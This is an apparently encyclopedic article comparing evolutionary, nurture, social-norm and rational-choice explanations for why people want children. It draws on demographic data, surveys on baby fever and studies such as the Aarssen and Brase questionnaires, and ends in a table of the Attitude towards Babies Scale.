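# The Human Desire for Children and the Gap Between Wanted and Achieved Family Size

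## What would it mean for evolution to have given people a desire for children?

The human desire for children is the wish to have and raise a child of one's own. Researchers study it partly because birth rates in wealthy countries have dropped below the level that would keep their populations steady, while many people there say they wanted more children than they had. Demographers, psychologists and evolutionary biologists disagree about where the wish comes from. Some think it evolved by natural selection. Others think only a desire for sex and a love of infants evolved, which together were enough to produce children before reliable contraception. On that view, people learn the wish for a child or work it out for themselves.

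### Fitness, selection and motive

In evolutionary biology, fitness is the number of descendants, or of gene copies, that an individual leaves relative to others. Through natural selection, inherited traits that raise fitness become more common over the generations. Even a small advantage can make a trait much more common. Suppose that carriers of some trait raise 2.1 children to adulthood on average, that everyone else raises 2.0, and that children take after their parents. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5 per cent a generation, and after fifty generations it is more than eleven times what it was at the start. More births do not always mean higher fitness. A woman who conceives again too soon after a birth may end up with fewer surviving children than one who waits, so selection can favour longer gaps between births.

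Why a trait evolved is a separate question from what a person with that trait wants. Hunger evolved because animals that sought food survived to reproduce more often than animals that did not, but a hungry person simply wants to eat and need not know that food supplies energy or have grandchildren in mind. The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), gave the usual definition of instinct as acting to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends". When surroundings change, people can satisfy a want without achieving the end it evolved to serve. For example, a diet drink satisfies a taste for sweetness that once led people to ripe fruit, but it supplies almost no energy.

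Evolution could have led people to have children through a direct desire for them or through indirect motives, also called proxies. A direct desire is a wish to have a child, felt before any child exists. An indirect motive is one that led to children in past environments without being a desire for them. Sexual desire is the standard example, since a couple can have sex with no thought of pregnancy and still conceive. Love of a newborn helps keep the child alive, but it requires a child to love, so it cannot by itself explain why anyone sets out to have a first one.

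A direct desire for children does not have to come from evolution. Someone who grows up in a society that prizes parenthood may want a child as directly as anyone could, having learned to want one much as other people learn to want a house. Evidence that people want children therefore does not show that evolution gave them the desire. The desire would also have to be an adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because those who had it left more descendants, and not a by-product of some other trait. A direct desire for children is also different from a desire for fitness. A couple who long for a child, have one and stop have got what they wanted, but they will probably leave fewer descendants than neighbours who never gave the matter much thought and had five.

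### The question Hobcraft and Kiernan asked

In *Becoming a parent in Europe* (1995), the demographers John Hobcraft and Kathleen Kiernan asked whether evolution predisposed people to have sex or to reproduce. Hobcraft later explained in *Reflections on Demographic, Evolutionary, and Genetic Approaches* (2003) that either predisposition would have ensured regular conception in a traditional society. Birth records from such societies therefore cannot show whether people wanted babies or only sex.

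Modern contraception and legal abortion changed that, and the two answers now have different consequences. If people have an innate push to reproduce, Hobcraft argued, then very low fertility requires strong opposing desires and strong controls to suppress it. If the push was only ever towards sex, fertility can be very low without them, because people can have sex using contraception and decide on other grounds whether to have children.

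How much we can learn from the past about whether people evolved a desire for children depends on how closely sex and conception were linked. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, objects that people could have sex without reproducing as soon as they worked out where babies come from, long before the Pill. This matters because selection could have favoured a desire for children only where some people could avoid having them. If couples in the distant past often avoided conception, those who wanted children would have left more descendants than those who wanted only sex, but if they seldom did, or did so unreliably, a separate desire for children would have made little difference. Hobcraft holds that modern contraception was the first highly reliable way to separate sex from conception, which implies that people could separate them to some extent before, but leaves open how much.

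Hobcraft and Kiernan also asked why, if the disposition to reproduce is strong and innate, so many societies and religions developed pronatalist norms, which are rules and expectations that push people to have children. In many cultures elders arrange marriages, and parents and parents-in-law press a new couple for an early first birth. These norms count against a very powerful innate drive, but less heavily against a moderate one. Elders have their own interests in lineage and inheritance, and their pressure shows at most that they wanted more grandchildren, or wanted them sooner, than the couple would have had without it, so the couple may still have wanted some children.

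### The competing accounts

Morgan and King (2001), in *Why Have Children in the 21st Century?*, reviewed possible reasons for having children in settings where children clearly cost their parents more than they bring in. They grouped the arguments into biological predisposition, social coercion and rational choice. On biology, they argued that evolution produced sets of genes that predispose people to have children by making sex and parenthood pleasurable. The social coercion arguments concern how far a society's institutions encourage or discourage births. In the rational choice arguments, people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of having a child, financial and otherwise.

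Rational choice does not really compete with biology or upbringing as an explanation for having children. A couple can calculate carefully, but the value they place on a child may still come from either one. Morgan and King note that arguments for the rationality of childbearing themselves appeal to biological predispositions. The dispute is over where the value comes from, and the biological explanation includes three distinct accounts that are often grouped together as "biological predisposition."

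The first of these, the indirect-motive account, says that evolution relied on sexual desire before conception and love of the child after birth. *The Cultural Evolution of Low Fertility* attributes to Turke (1989) the claim that humans have no strong intrinsic motive to conceive apart from the motive to have sex. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) compares evolutionary explanations for small families, including the related "adaptive lag" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, selection never shaped human psychology to optimise family size, and low fertility results when contraception separates sex from reproduction.

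In *The Limits to Low Fertility*, Foster (2000) proposed the nurture account, which holds that people evolved a predisposition towards nurturing behaviour and not towards having children as such. Humans can also become aware of their own predispositions, an ability Foster thought unique to them. A woman who looks after a friend's baby and notices how much she enjoys it can conclude that she wants one herself. Her wish is direct in the sense defined above, since she wants a child before she has one, but it did not evolve as a unit, because it combines an evolved need to nurture with an inference.

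On the direct-desire account, natural selection produced the desire for children itself. Its defenders often point to baby fever, a strong longing to have a baby. *Ga ga for goo goo*, a Kansas State University news release on the work of Gary and Sandra Brase, describes the adaptationist reading of baby fever as an emotional signal from one part of the mind to the others that this could be a good time to have a child. The desire may vary in strength. Rotkirch (2026), in *Think about it all the time*, argues that young women in particular have evolved to be sensitive to cues about timing. A committed partner, help from kin and friends with babies favor having a child, while loneliness or scarcity favors waiting. She cites a study she worked on that used Finnish population registers covering parents born between 1960 and 1980. Those who had lost a parent or sibling had their first child earlier,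 and those who stood to lose more income by becoming parents had it later. Both results fit her view, but the registers don't measure desire, and a couple with no evolved desire for children could also have delayed a birth to protect their income.

According to the social-norm account, people want children mainly because their society teaches them to. In the version the Brases set out to test, this teaching is part of a gender role, and women think they should have children because society says so.

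A stronger idea than any of these is that people seek to maximise their descendants. Caplan points out that, if so, the demand for children should be as resilient as the demand for food, and people should respond to prosperity by having very large families. Few evolutionary researchers defend the idea in that form. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues argue that selection produced a flexible system of responses that regulates both the number of births and the investment in each child. They argue that this system fits the conditions of foraging life, in which children needed years of learning to become competent adults. In those conditions, people with such a system might have behaved roughly as if they were maximising descendants, even if they did not want to, but the system need not produce the same result in a city.

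### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different predictions once people can have sex without conceiving. The entries below describe what to expect under each account if it were the whole explanation.

| Account | Childlessness | Number of children wanted | Longing before a first birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect motive | Can become common, and need not distress the childless | No particular number, possibly none | Rare or faint |
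| Nurture | A minority choice; caring for other people's children may partly meet the need | At least one, for most women | Common, and strongest after contact with babies |
| Direct desire | Mostly unwanted, and painful for many | At least one, with more or fewer as conditions look good or bad | Common, even in people who have had little to do with babies |
| Social norm | Rises as disapproval of it fades | Whatever the surrounding society treats as normal | Follows what people learn about gender roles |
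| Maximising descendants | Almost never a choice for anyone able to raise a child | As many as could thrive, so more with wealth | Strong, and no weaker after the second child |

The explanations for why people want children are hard to separate in practice. A wish for two children fits nearly all of them, because a norm of two, a satisfied need to nurture and a moderate innate wish would each produce it. Longing for a child before a first birth is a better test, since it has no obvious source if evolution gave people only indirect motives, such as a love of infants. Even then, the longing could be love of infants prompted by someone else's baby. The strongest evidence for an innate wish would be people who long for a baby without much exposure to babies or much pressure to have one.

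Foster predicted that the need to nurture, together with normative pressure, would ensure that most women want at least one child, and she inferred that fertility had probably already reached its floor. Her prediction about wanting a child is more secure than her inference about fertility. If 60 per cent of women had exactly one child and the rest had none, most women would be mothers, but the average would be 0.6 children per woman, far below anything Foster had seen in a national population. Hobcraft argued that pregnancy and contact with one's own child appear to strengthen nurturing, so a woman with one child ought to want a second more than she wanted the first, and something must be holding that back. Still, of American women aged 40 to 44 in 2004 who had at least one child, 78.4 per cent had gone on to have a second, according to census figures in Preston and Sten (2023), in *The Future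 of American Fertility*. They also cite a Bulgarian study in which people's motives changed between births. Beliefs that a child would strengthen relations with one's partner and parents best predicted a first birth, while the belief that a child would bring more joy best predicted a second. This pattern fits the idea that love of children arrives with the first child, though the evidence comes from one country and from stated attitudes.

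### Births as evidence about wants

Arguments about the desire for children use three measures of births. The total fertility rate is the number of births a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a single year. Completed fertility is the average number of children that members of a group born in the same years have had by the end of their reproductive lives. Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.08 children per woman in developed countries. It exceeds two because some girls die before they can become mothers and because slightly more boys than girls are born. The total fertility rate is available every year, but it drops when women postpone births, even if they eventually have just as many. Preston and Sten cite an estimate that postponement lowered the rate by 0.26 children per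 woman across 18 European countries between 1990 and 1997. Completed fertility avoids this distortion but is known only decades later.

By 2000, nearly half the world's population lived in countries with fertility at or below replacement level, as Morgan noted in a later article. *Fears and desires*, an article on women's wish for children in Türkiye, cites OECD data putting the average total fertility rate across the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries at 1.43 in 2023. Türkiye's rate fell from 2.38 in 2001 to 1.48 in 2024. The United States' rate stayed between 1.98 and 2.08 from 1989 into the mid-2000s and has since dropped well below two.

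Preston and Sten, whose data end at about that point, used the American plateau to answer Morgan and King's question. They argued that if people had no compelling reason to have children, fertility might approach zero. The reason could not be economic, because children were probably a net cost to their parents even in hunter-gatherer societies. Social pressure had weakened, with American surveys showing a huge fall during the 1960s and 1970s in the belief that people ought to have children. Marriage had become less stable, and women had more to lose by leaving work. Births held up anyway, so Preston and Sten concluded that having children must be a powerful goal for most American women.

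The argument counts against the simplest social-norm account, since a wish that came only from pressure should have weakened with the pressure. It is weaker against the indirect-motive account. American mothers described 14 per cent of births between 1997 and 2002 as unwanted at the time of conception and another 21 per cent as mistimed, so a good part of the plateau came from sex without a plan for a child. The later decline also weakens the inference, because if a strong desire for children explains the plateau, an equally strong obstacle is needed to explain the fall. Such obstacles may exist, but showing whether people met them or simply wanted fewer children requires evidence about their desires as well as birth rates.

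## Why might sexual desire and love of infants have been enough for evolution?

According to the indirect-motive account, wanting children beforehand would have added little to fitness, because sex already led to births and parents already loved their babies. Whether this is right depends on how much control people in the past had over conception.

### The argument from sex and care

A desire for children is an adaptation only if ancestral people differed genetically in how much they wanted children, and those who wanted them more left more descendants because of that desire. The anthropologist Donald Symons set out these conditions for adaptations in general in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990). The indirect-motive account is compatible with the first condition but not the second.

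The argument is that people could have and raise children without first wanting them. Adults wanted sex and had it often. *Sex and the Birth-Rate* (Potts, 1997) describes conception as a chance event amid frequent and mostly infertile sex, so nobody had to aim at it. After a birth, breastfeeding delayed the next pregnancy, usually for several years, without anyone planning the gap, and the baby prompted its parents to care for it. If two women had sex equally often, and one longed for a baby while the other never thought about it, they would have had about the same number of children and cared for them about equally well, so selection would have had no difference to act on. Robert Wright writes in *The Moral Animal* (1994), in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, that natural selection designed people "to love sex and then to love the consequences that materialize nine months later".

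Birth rates without contraception fit this picture. *Understanding variation in human fertility* (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) compares 70 "natural fertility" populations, where couples do not deliberately limit family size, with 70 where they do. Women averaged 6.1 children in the first group and 2.6 in the second. *The impact of freedom on fertility decline* (Campbell, Prata and Potts, 2013) adds that people everywhere have sex far more often than they need to for the number of children they want, so women who cannot separate sex from childbearing have large families by default. But these birth rates would also fit people who wanted all their children. The Hutterites, a North American religious sect with the highest fertility on record, prized large families, and their married women averaged almost 11 children in the early twentieth century.

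Symons gave another reason to doubt that people needed a conscious wish for children. In *Sexual Choice*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Evolution of Human Sexuality*, he argued that the body works more efficiently when it handles what it can without conscious thought, as with digestion or blinking, and that the mind is usually about "the rare, the difficult, and the future". For a healthy young couple with no contraception, conceiving was neither rare nor difficult. He also argued that a simple desire can work well only because something else limits it. If mothers always wean their babies earlier than would be best for the baby, selection might favour babies that always resist weaning. This resistance does no harm until a mother lets her child nurse for as long as it likes. Sexual desire may be similar. It needed no target number of children while breastfeeding and hardship limited how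 often women conceived, but it offers no guidance to a couple who can prevent conception.

Some of the arguments for this view prove less than they seem to. Symons compared a mind with a general drive to maximise descendants to a chess program that contains only the rule "win", which would never tell the program how to move. He also observed that everyone knows of couples with ordinary means and very large families, yet few people copy them. Both points count against a drive to have as many descendants as possible, but not against a desire for some children, since a person who wants two children will also decline to have eight. Potts denies only that people have a biological predisposition to a specific number of children, which leaves room for a predisposition to have some. A 1995 review of Wright's book in Times Higher Education objected that the human genome contains no instruction to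 "Go forth and multiply", because genes build a body and do not steer it from moment to moment. But the genome contains no instruction to have sex either. If genes can build a brain that enjoys sex, they could also build one that enjoys the thought of a baby, and the question is whether such genes would have spread.

Caplan objects that people craved descendants long before contraception. In Genesis, God promises Abraham offspring as numerous as the stars, and in Deuteronomy he threatens to leave the disobedient few in number. These passages show that some ancient people valued descendants highly and expected others to do the same. But the texts come from settled, patriarchal societies in which sons inherited land and fought wars, so the craving could have come from custom as easily as from selection.

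### What unintended pregnancies show

Sex without a plan for a child still produces a large share of pregnancies. Bearak and colleagues (2020), in *Unintended pregnancy and abortion by income, region, and the legal status of abortion*, estimated that 48 per cent of the world's pregnancies between 2015 and 2019 were unintended, or about 121 million a year. Sear and colleagues report that nearly half of pregnancies are unintended in both Europe and the United States, where most women have good access to contraception.

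Unintended pregnancies make up a much smaller share of births, because many of them end in abortion (61 per cent, by Bearak and colleagues' estimate). Of every 100 pregnancies, about 48 were unintended, and about 19 of those did not end in abortion. Adding the 52 intended pregnancies and ignoring miscarriages, a little over a quarter of the pregnancies that continued were unintended.

Unintended pregnancies also include mistimed ones, not just unwanted ones. A woman who hopes to have a baby in three years and conceives this year has an unintended pregnancy, but she does want children. The share of pregnancies that are unintended depends on access to contraception and on how well people use it, so it could fall by half without any change in what people want. Roughly half of pregnancies are intended. Most of those women stopped using contraception, or never started, because they wanted a baby,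 and sexual desire cannot explain that decision.

### Choice before modern contraception

The two women in the argument above have the same number of children only if neither can control how many she has. Historical and anthropological records show that people often could. The Kahun Papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BC, includes contraceptive recipes, including a pessary of crocodile dung. George Devereux, in *A Study of Abortion in Primitive Societies* (1955), gathered reports from some 400 preindustrial societies and concluded that abortion was universal. Among the Yoruba of Nigeria, mothers traditionally abstained from sex for two years or more after a birth. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, in *Homicide* (1988), found accounts of infanticide in the ethnographic records of 39 of the 60 societies they searched. Parents killed newborns most often when the husband doubted that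 he was the father, when the baby was deformed or ill, or when the mother could not cope, for instance after having twins or giving birth too soon after her last child.

Abstinence, contraception and abortion happen before there is a baby to love. A woman who longs for a child would use them less, so the longing could raise her fitness. Infanticide happens after birth, so it would expose love of the newborn to selection more than any earlier wish for a child. It also shows that this love is not automatic, which matters for an account that relies on parents to care for the baby once it arrives.

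It is less clear how often people decided such things deliberately. Sear and colleagues cite Caroline Bledsoe's fieldwork in the Gambia, where couples actively planned to avoid births too close together. They also cite Kate Fisher's interviews about British couples in the early twentieth century, who seldom discussed limiting births, and they warn that people may invent reasons for what they have already done. Some spacing needed no decision. Nicholas Blurton Jones modelled the long gaps between births among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, whose women carried small children and gathered food over long distances. In his model, a long gap best balanced childbearing against foraging, and the mother's body could have produced it in response to her energy reserves. Many evolutionary demographers assume that physiology mattered more than behaviour for most of human history.

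Still, even a little choice could have a large effect over many generations. Suppose only one woman in twenty ever has a real choice about having another child who would survive, and a stronger wish for children leads her to have it. If women otherwise raise two children on average, the wish adds 0.05 of a child to the average, an advantage of 2.5 per cent a generation. If daughters took after their mothers completely, the ratio of women with the stronger wish to women without it would grow about 140-fold in 200 generations, or roughly 5,000 years. If daughters inherited only a quarter of the advantage, the same change would take about 800 generations, or 20,000 years, which is still a short time for a species some 300,000 years old.

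The weak point of that sum is the assumption that an extra child always helps. Most of the practices above affect when people have children, and few people used them to have none. A woman so eager for a baby that she gave up spacing her births might have lost more children than she gained. Selection through such choices would therefore favour a wish for children that varies with circumstances, and would act only weakly on the wish to have any child at all.

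Symons himself gave the best argument that rare choices matter. Elders arranged most first marriages in preliterate societies, but he argued that selection can still favour desires about whom to marry, even if people seldom act on them, because complicated social lives always leave some room to satisfy them. A young person's feelings may also influence the elders who decide. He was writing about partners, but the same reasoning applies to having children. A wife who badly wanted a baby, or badly did not, could sometimes have affected whether she had one.

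The biologist Nancy Burley argued in 1979 that once women understood where babies came from, those who could tell when they were ovulating would avoid sex at that time, because childbirth was painful and dangerous. Women who could not tell would have more children, and so human ovulation became hard to detect. *Human Fertility, Evolutionary Biology, and the Demographic Transition* (Barkow and Burley, 1980) applied this theory to the fall in modern birth rates. On this reasoning, birth rates drop when contraception lets women act on an old reluctance to give birth. The theory supports the indirect-motive account by implying that any wish for a baby was too weak to overcome the fear of birth. But it also undermines the account, because it requires that ancestral women had enough control over conception for selection to act on it. The usual explanation for hidden ovulation is instead that it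 helped women keep male partners who would support their children. ASU News' *Competition among human females likely contributed to concealed ovulation* (2021) describes a computer simulation in which it evolved because it hid fertility from other women.

Kramer, Hackman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition*, followed women's births in a Maya community over 90 years. When contraception arrived, it had little effect on family size at first, because women adopted it only at the end of their childbearing years. This suggests that women had not always been reluctant to have many children, since contraception should then have cut family size immediately. Kramer and colleagues think the women kept having children as a hedge while they could not tell whether smaller families would be better. The women may also have wanted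 most of the children they had.

According to *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?*, fertility in Japan was falling for decades before the government legalised the contraceptive pill in 1999, and Albanian fertility fell steeply between 1960 and 1990, although contraception became legal there only in 1992. Potts holds that people cannot make choices about family size without realistic access to birth control technology, but these cases suggest that determined couples can do a good deal to limit births without it, at least in recent times.

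### Did ancestral people know that sex causes babies?

Wanting a baby can lead a woman to have sex only if she knows that sex causes pregnancy. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and Anne Buchanan argued in *Sex Makes Babies*, a 2017 essay in the magazine Aeon, that as far as anyone can tell, no other animal knows this. Chimpanzees mate and care for their young without needing to connect the two. The connection is hard to see because most sex does not lead to pregnancy and months pass before a pregnancy shows. Humans had to reason about hidden causes to work it out, and they probably needed language to pass the conclusion on.

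Nobody can date the discovery that sex leads to babies, since it left no trace in bones or stone tools. Herding animals would have made the link obvious, but people began herding only in the last 10,000 years or so, and foragers who have never kept livestock also know of it. Bronislaw Malinowski's well-known claim from the 1920s that the Trobriand Islanders, in what is now Papua New Guinea, were ignorant of the link is doubtful. He wrote that they thought spirits put babies into women, but they also told him that a virgin could not conceive, and later anthropologists suspected that he had mistaken a doctrine about kinship for ignorance.

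If people learned late that sex causes pregnancy, a desire to have a baby had less time to evolve. Before then, a longing for babies could have led a woman to hold other people's infants or to spare her own newborn in a hard year. The longing would have spread only as far as those acts raised her fitness. But even 50,000 years is about 2,000 generations, which is long enough for weak selection to matter. Learning the connection late therefore limits how finely selection could have shaped a wish to conceive, but does not rule one out.

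### Aarssen's legacy and leisure drives

The biologist Lonnie Aarssen accepts that people could sometimes control births, but Aarssen and Altman (2012), in *Fertility Preference Inversely Related to 'Legacy Drive' in Women*, argue that men dominated women throughout most of human evolution and largely decided whether women had children. In their view, most women became mothers because men wanted sex or heirs. A woman who would have preferred to have no children could rarely act on that preference, so selection did not remove it. For the same reason, selection did little to strengthen a "parenting drive", their term for an attraction to parenthood itself.

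Aarssen and Altman propose that two other drives did evolve, both as responses to the knowledge that we will die. A legacy drive makes people want to leave something of themselves behind, and a leisure drive distracts them from the thought of death. Children once satisfied the legacy drive, because they carry on their parents' ideas and habits along with their genes. Fame, discoveries and careers can satisfy it too. Men could pursue these and still have children, but a woman who pursues them has less time and energy for pregnancy and childcare. Aarssen and Altman argue that many women, now able to choose, pursue achievement and leisure, and some choose to have no children.

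Part of this theory involves a direct desire for children. Aarssen and Altman say that selection favoured men's wish for a son to carry on their name, and a man with that wish wants a child before the child exists. They also grant that selection could act on men's preferences about family size, because men were free to act on them. But men pass their genes to daughters as well as sons, so if selection made men want children, women would have come to want them too, unless the genes responsible worked only in men. It is also unclear whether men always had such control. Dyble and colleagues (2015), in *Sex Equality Can Explain the Unique Social Structure of Hunter-Gatherer Bands*, studied two foraging peoples, the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of Congo. The mix of relatives and non-relatives in their camps matched a model in which husbands and wives had an equal say over where to live.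 Deciding where to live is different from deciding whether to have a baby, but the finding makes it harder to assume that women in the distant past had no say at home.

To test the theory, Aarssen and Altman emailed students and staff at Queen's University in Canada, and 1,115 people answered, 351 men and 764 women. They asked respondents how many biological children they would like to have over their lifetimes, and how important five goals were to them on a scale from 1 to 5: wealth, a rewarding career, fame, new ideas or discoveries, and inspiring others with their religious beliefs. Men wanted 2.20 children on average and women 2.24.

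| Goal | Correlation with children wanted, women | Correlation with children wanted, men |
|---|---|---|
| Financial wealth | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Rewarding career | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Fame | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| New ideas or discoveries | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Religious inspiration | 0.17 | −0.07 |

The correlations for fame, ideas and religion were statistically significant among women, and the one for a career fell just short, while none was significant among men. The theory predicts that pattern, but the effects are small. The correlation of −0.16 for ideas means interest in discoveries accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in how many children women wanted. The survey also had more than twice as many women as men, so it could detect weaker correlations among women. The difference between the sexes is unlikely to be chance for ideas (p ≈ 0.03) but could easily be chance for fame (p ≈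 0.18), by a standard test for comparing two correlations.

Even if the difference between the sexes were well established, it could be explained without a legacy drive. In *Researcher wonders about parents of the future* (Craig, 2013), a university news release, Aarssen himself suggested that the pattern appeared only in women because men do not go through pregnancy. A woman who expects a child to set back her career more than it would a man's has a reason to want fewer children if she cares about her career, regardless of how her ancestors evolved.

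Aarssen and Altman reasoned that men should want more children than women, since selection had more chance to act on men's preferences, but the averages were almost the same. They suggest that sex drive probably mattered more to men's fitness than any wish for children. Women wanted 2.24 children on average, well above the Canadian rate of about 1.6 births per woman at the time. Aarssen and Altman say this may reflect what young women have learned they ought to want, or it may be an early sign of a spreading parenting drive. The wish would be innate only under the second reading, and the survey can't show which is correct.

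### From caring for babies to wanting one

In Foster's nurture account, people's evolved enjoyment of caring for babies leads them to want one. If so, researchers should find that people respond to infants before having any of their own, that those who respond more strongly want children more, and that contact with babies increases this desire.

There is good evidence that infants' appearance makes adults feel tender and want to care for them. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain features of the young, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks, trigger this response. *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults* (Glocker et al., 2009) tested this with photographs of real infants, each altered to make one version with more of these features and another with fewer. The 122 undergraduates who rated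 the pictures found the more babyish faces cuter, and felt a stronger urge to look after them, than the unaltered or less babyish ones. In a separate brain-imaging study of 16 women without children, Glocker's group found that more babyish faces also produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

So people can feel drawn to an infant without having given birth. Wright's account, in which love follows nine months after sex, leaves this out, though a defender can fairly say that the response evolved for one's own children and that other people's babies also trigger it. Either way, wanting to look after the baby in a photograph is very different from wanting to have a baby.

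Interest in infants also changes with age. Maestripieri and Pelka (2002), in *Sex Differences in Interest in Infants across the Lifespan*, gave children, adolescents, young adults and older people questionnaires and showed them pictures of human and animal infants and adults. Females were more interested in infants than males at every age. Male interest stayed about the same with age, but female interest was highest in childhood and adolescence and lower afterwards. Maestripieri and Pelka interpret this as an adaptation for parenting that helps girls learn to handle babies before they have their own. Girls also get more dolls and more encouragement to play with them, which could explain some of the difference, although young females also handle infants more than young males do in many monkey species. The age pattern doesn't fit well with Foster's account. If enjoying babies were the main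 source of the wish for a child, one might expect the enjoyment to be strongest in the years when women have children, but it had already declined by then.

In other mammals, hormones prepare a mother to care for her young. A virgin female rat at first avoids or ignores pups, while a rat that has just given birth looks after them at once. The psychologists Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt showed that something in the blood was responsible, because virgin rats that received a transfusion from a new mother began caring for pups within about a day. Rosenblatt had found earlier that virgin females, and even males, would start to care for pups without a transfusion after several days with them. Rats can thus become caregivers through the hormones of pregnancy and birth or through contact with the young. As far as anyone knows, they do so without ever having wished for pups, which shows that sex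 and care can be enough for a mammal. Humans differ in being able to anticipate how caring for a baby will feel, and Foster's argument starts from that difference.

This tendency varies between people. The psychologist Mark Schaller and his colleagues describe a "parental care motivational system", a set of feelings and impulses that evolved to make adults protect and nurture the young and that strangers' babies can also set off. Buckels, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Differences in Activation of the Parental Care Motivational System*, devised a 25-item questionnaire to measure this system and tested it on 1,608 adults. High scorers felt more tenderness towards infants and chose to spend more time caring for infants in pictures. Among people without children, higher scorers also wanted children more.

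That last result is what Foster would predict, but it does not show whether the tenderness or the wish for children came first. Someone who already hopes for a family may describe herself as tender towards babies because of that hope, and people who grew up in families that valued children may score high on both. Evolution could also have produced a direct desire for children along with the tenderness. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change how much contact people have with babies and see whether their wish for children changes.

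An Australian trial came close to doing so by accident. Brinkman and colleagues (2016), in *Efficacy of Infant Simulator Programmes to Prevent Teenage Pregnancy*, randomly assigned 57 schools in Western Australia either to a programme in which girls aged 13 to 15 looked after a crying, feeding doll over a weekend or to the usual health lessons. Health officials hoped the experience would put the girls off pregnancy. The researchers followed 2,834 girls until the age of 20. By then, 8 per cent of those in the doll schools had given birth, compared with 4 per cent of the others. On the nurture account, looking after the doll, and the attention that came with it, may have made motherhood more appealing. But more girls in the doll schools also had abortions, 9 per cent against 6 per cent, so the programme seems to have increased pregnancies in general, not only wanted ones. A doll is also a poor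 substitute for a baby, and teenagers may respond differently from adults.

### Will most women go on wanting a child?

Recent surveys suggest that most women still want at least one child, as Foster forecast, though the majority may be smaller than she expected. Only 10 per cent of the women in the Queen's survey, a highly educated group with strong career ambitions, wanted no children. But in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2024, 45 per cent of childless American women aged 18 to 34 said they wanted children someday, compared with 57 per cent of childless men the same age. These figures leave out women who were already mothers, so a majority of all young women probably had or wanted a child, and many of the rest were unsure.

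The forecast that most women will keep wanting a child supports Foster's nurture account only if other explanations predict something different. A strong norm of parenthood could produce the same result by itself. The account gains support if women still want children where social pressure to have them has faded. American births held up under those conditions until the mid-2000s.

The nurture account also gives a reason to doubt the forecast, because it holds that people learn they want a baby by looking after one. A woman who grows up with no younger siblings, few cousins and friends who have children late may reach thirty without having held an infant for more than a few minutes. As families shrink, more women will be in her position, and on Foster's own account fewer women will discover that they want a child.

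## Is "baby fever" a distinct emotion, and what sets it off?

Many people describe baby fever as a longing that came over them rather than a decision they made. They can feel it before they have children, so if it is distinct from sexual desire, the indirect-motive account is incomplete. Even then, the nurture and social-norm accounts might explain it as well as the direct-desire account does.

### Wanting a baby compared with wanting sex

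In *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, Brase and Brase (2012) found no earlier psychological research on baby fever, so they first checked whether people experience it. They became interested in the subject after their second child was born, when Sandra Brase noticed that her own desire for more children had changed.

Researchers have considered whether baby fever comes from social norms, is an adaptation for timing births, or is a by-product of the urge to nurture. The by-product explanation is the same as Foster's nurture account, except that it leaves out conscious reasoning.

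The Brases gave questionnaires to 337 undergraduates and then to an older, more varied group of 853 people recruited online. They asked how wanting a baby ranked against other desires, such as those for sex, money and fame. One question was meant to separate baby fever from a calm plan to have children. According to Live Science, the question asked how often people felt a bodily desire for "the feel, sight and smell of an infant" beside them. On a scale from 1 to 9, women's answers averaged 4.22 and men's 2.69.

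*Ga ga for goo goo* reports that women wanted a baby more often than they wanted sex, while men wanted sex more often than a baby. The difference between the sexes also appeared in the online sample. This is good evidence against the pure indirect-motive account, which treats the wish for a baby as only sexual desire. If that account were right, the sex that wanted intercourse more often should also have wanted babies more often, but the Brases found the opposite.

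Social expectations alone could produce this pattern, because women may understate how often they want sex and men may be reluctant to admit that they want a baby. The averages are also modest, with women's a little below the midpoint of the scale and men's near the bottom. And someone who enjoys holding a nephew could give a high rating to the question about the feel and smell of an infant without wanting to be pregnant or to bring up a child.

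The Brases tested the social-norm account by asking students how strongly they believed in traditional gender roles. If women want babies because they have learned that motherhood is their role, those who believe this most firmly should want babies most. Gary Brase told Live Science that gender-role norms did little to explain the desire. This counts against gender-role beliefs as the source, but a comparison between students could not show the effect of a norm they all shared. If nearly all of them had grown up expecting to become parents, for example, that expectation could have raised everyone's desire by about the same amount.

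In the online sample, older women and women who already had children wanted a baby less often, while men's desire rose with age. On average, men and women wanted a baby equally often in their thirties, and men in their forties wanted one more often than women of the same age. The lower desire among mothers fits the idea that having children satisfies the desire for them. It does not fit Hobcraft's expectation that contact with her own child should make a woman want a second more than she wanted the first.

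Gary Brase could not yet explain the rise among men. Men in their forties can usually still father children, while most women that age are near the end of their fertile years, so if the desire for a baby depends on being able to have one, it would last longer in men. However, the Brases compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they aged. Men in their forties may have grown up with different ideas about fatherhood from men in their twenties, and some may have volunteered for a survey about babies because they were already thinking about having one.

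### What the longing consists of

The Brases also asked people what made them want a baby and what put them off, and built a questionnaire from the replies. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike, and identified three groups: positive exposure (pleasant encounters with babies), negative exposure (unpleasant encounters), and trade-offs (things a parent might have to give up). Brase and Brase's *Attitude towards Babies Scale (ABS)* (2012) contains 24 statements, which people rate on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Each person's score for a group is the average of their answers in that group.

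| Factor | Number of statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive exposure | 10 | "After holding and cuddling someone else's baby, I want a baby of my own." "Seeing pregnant women makes me want to have a baby." |
| Negative exposure | 8 | "Dealing with the needs and wants of children is annoying." "I do not like looking after children." |
| Trade-offs | 6 | "Having a baby of my own would cost too much money." "Having a baby would destroy my social life." |

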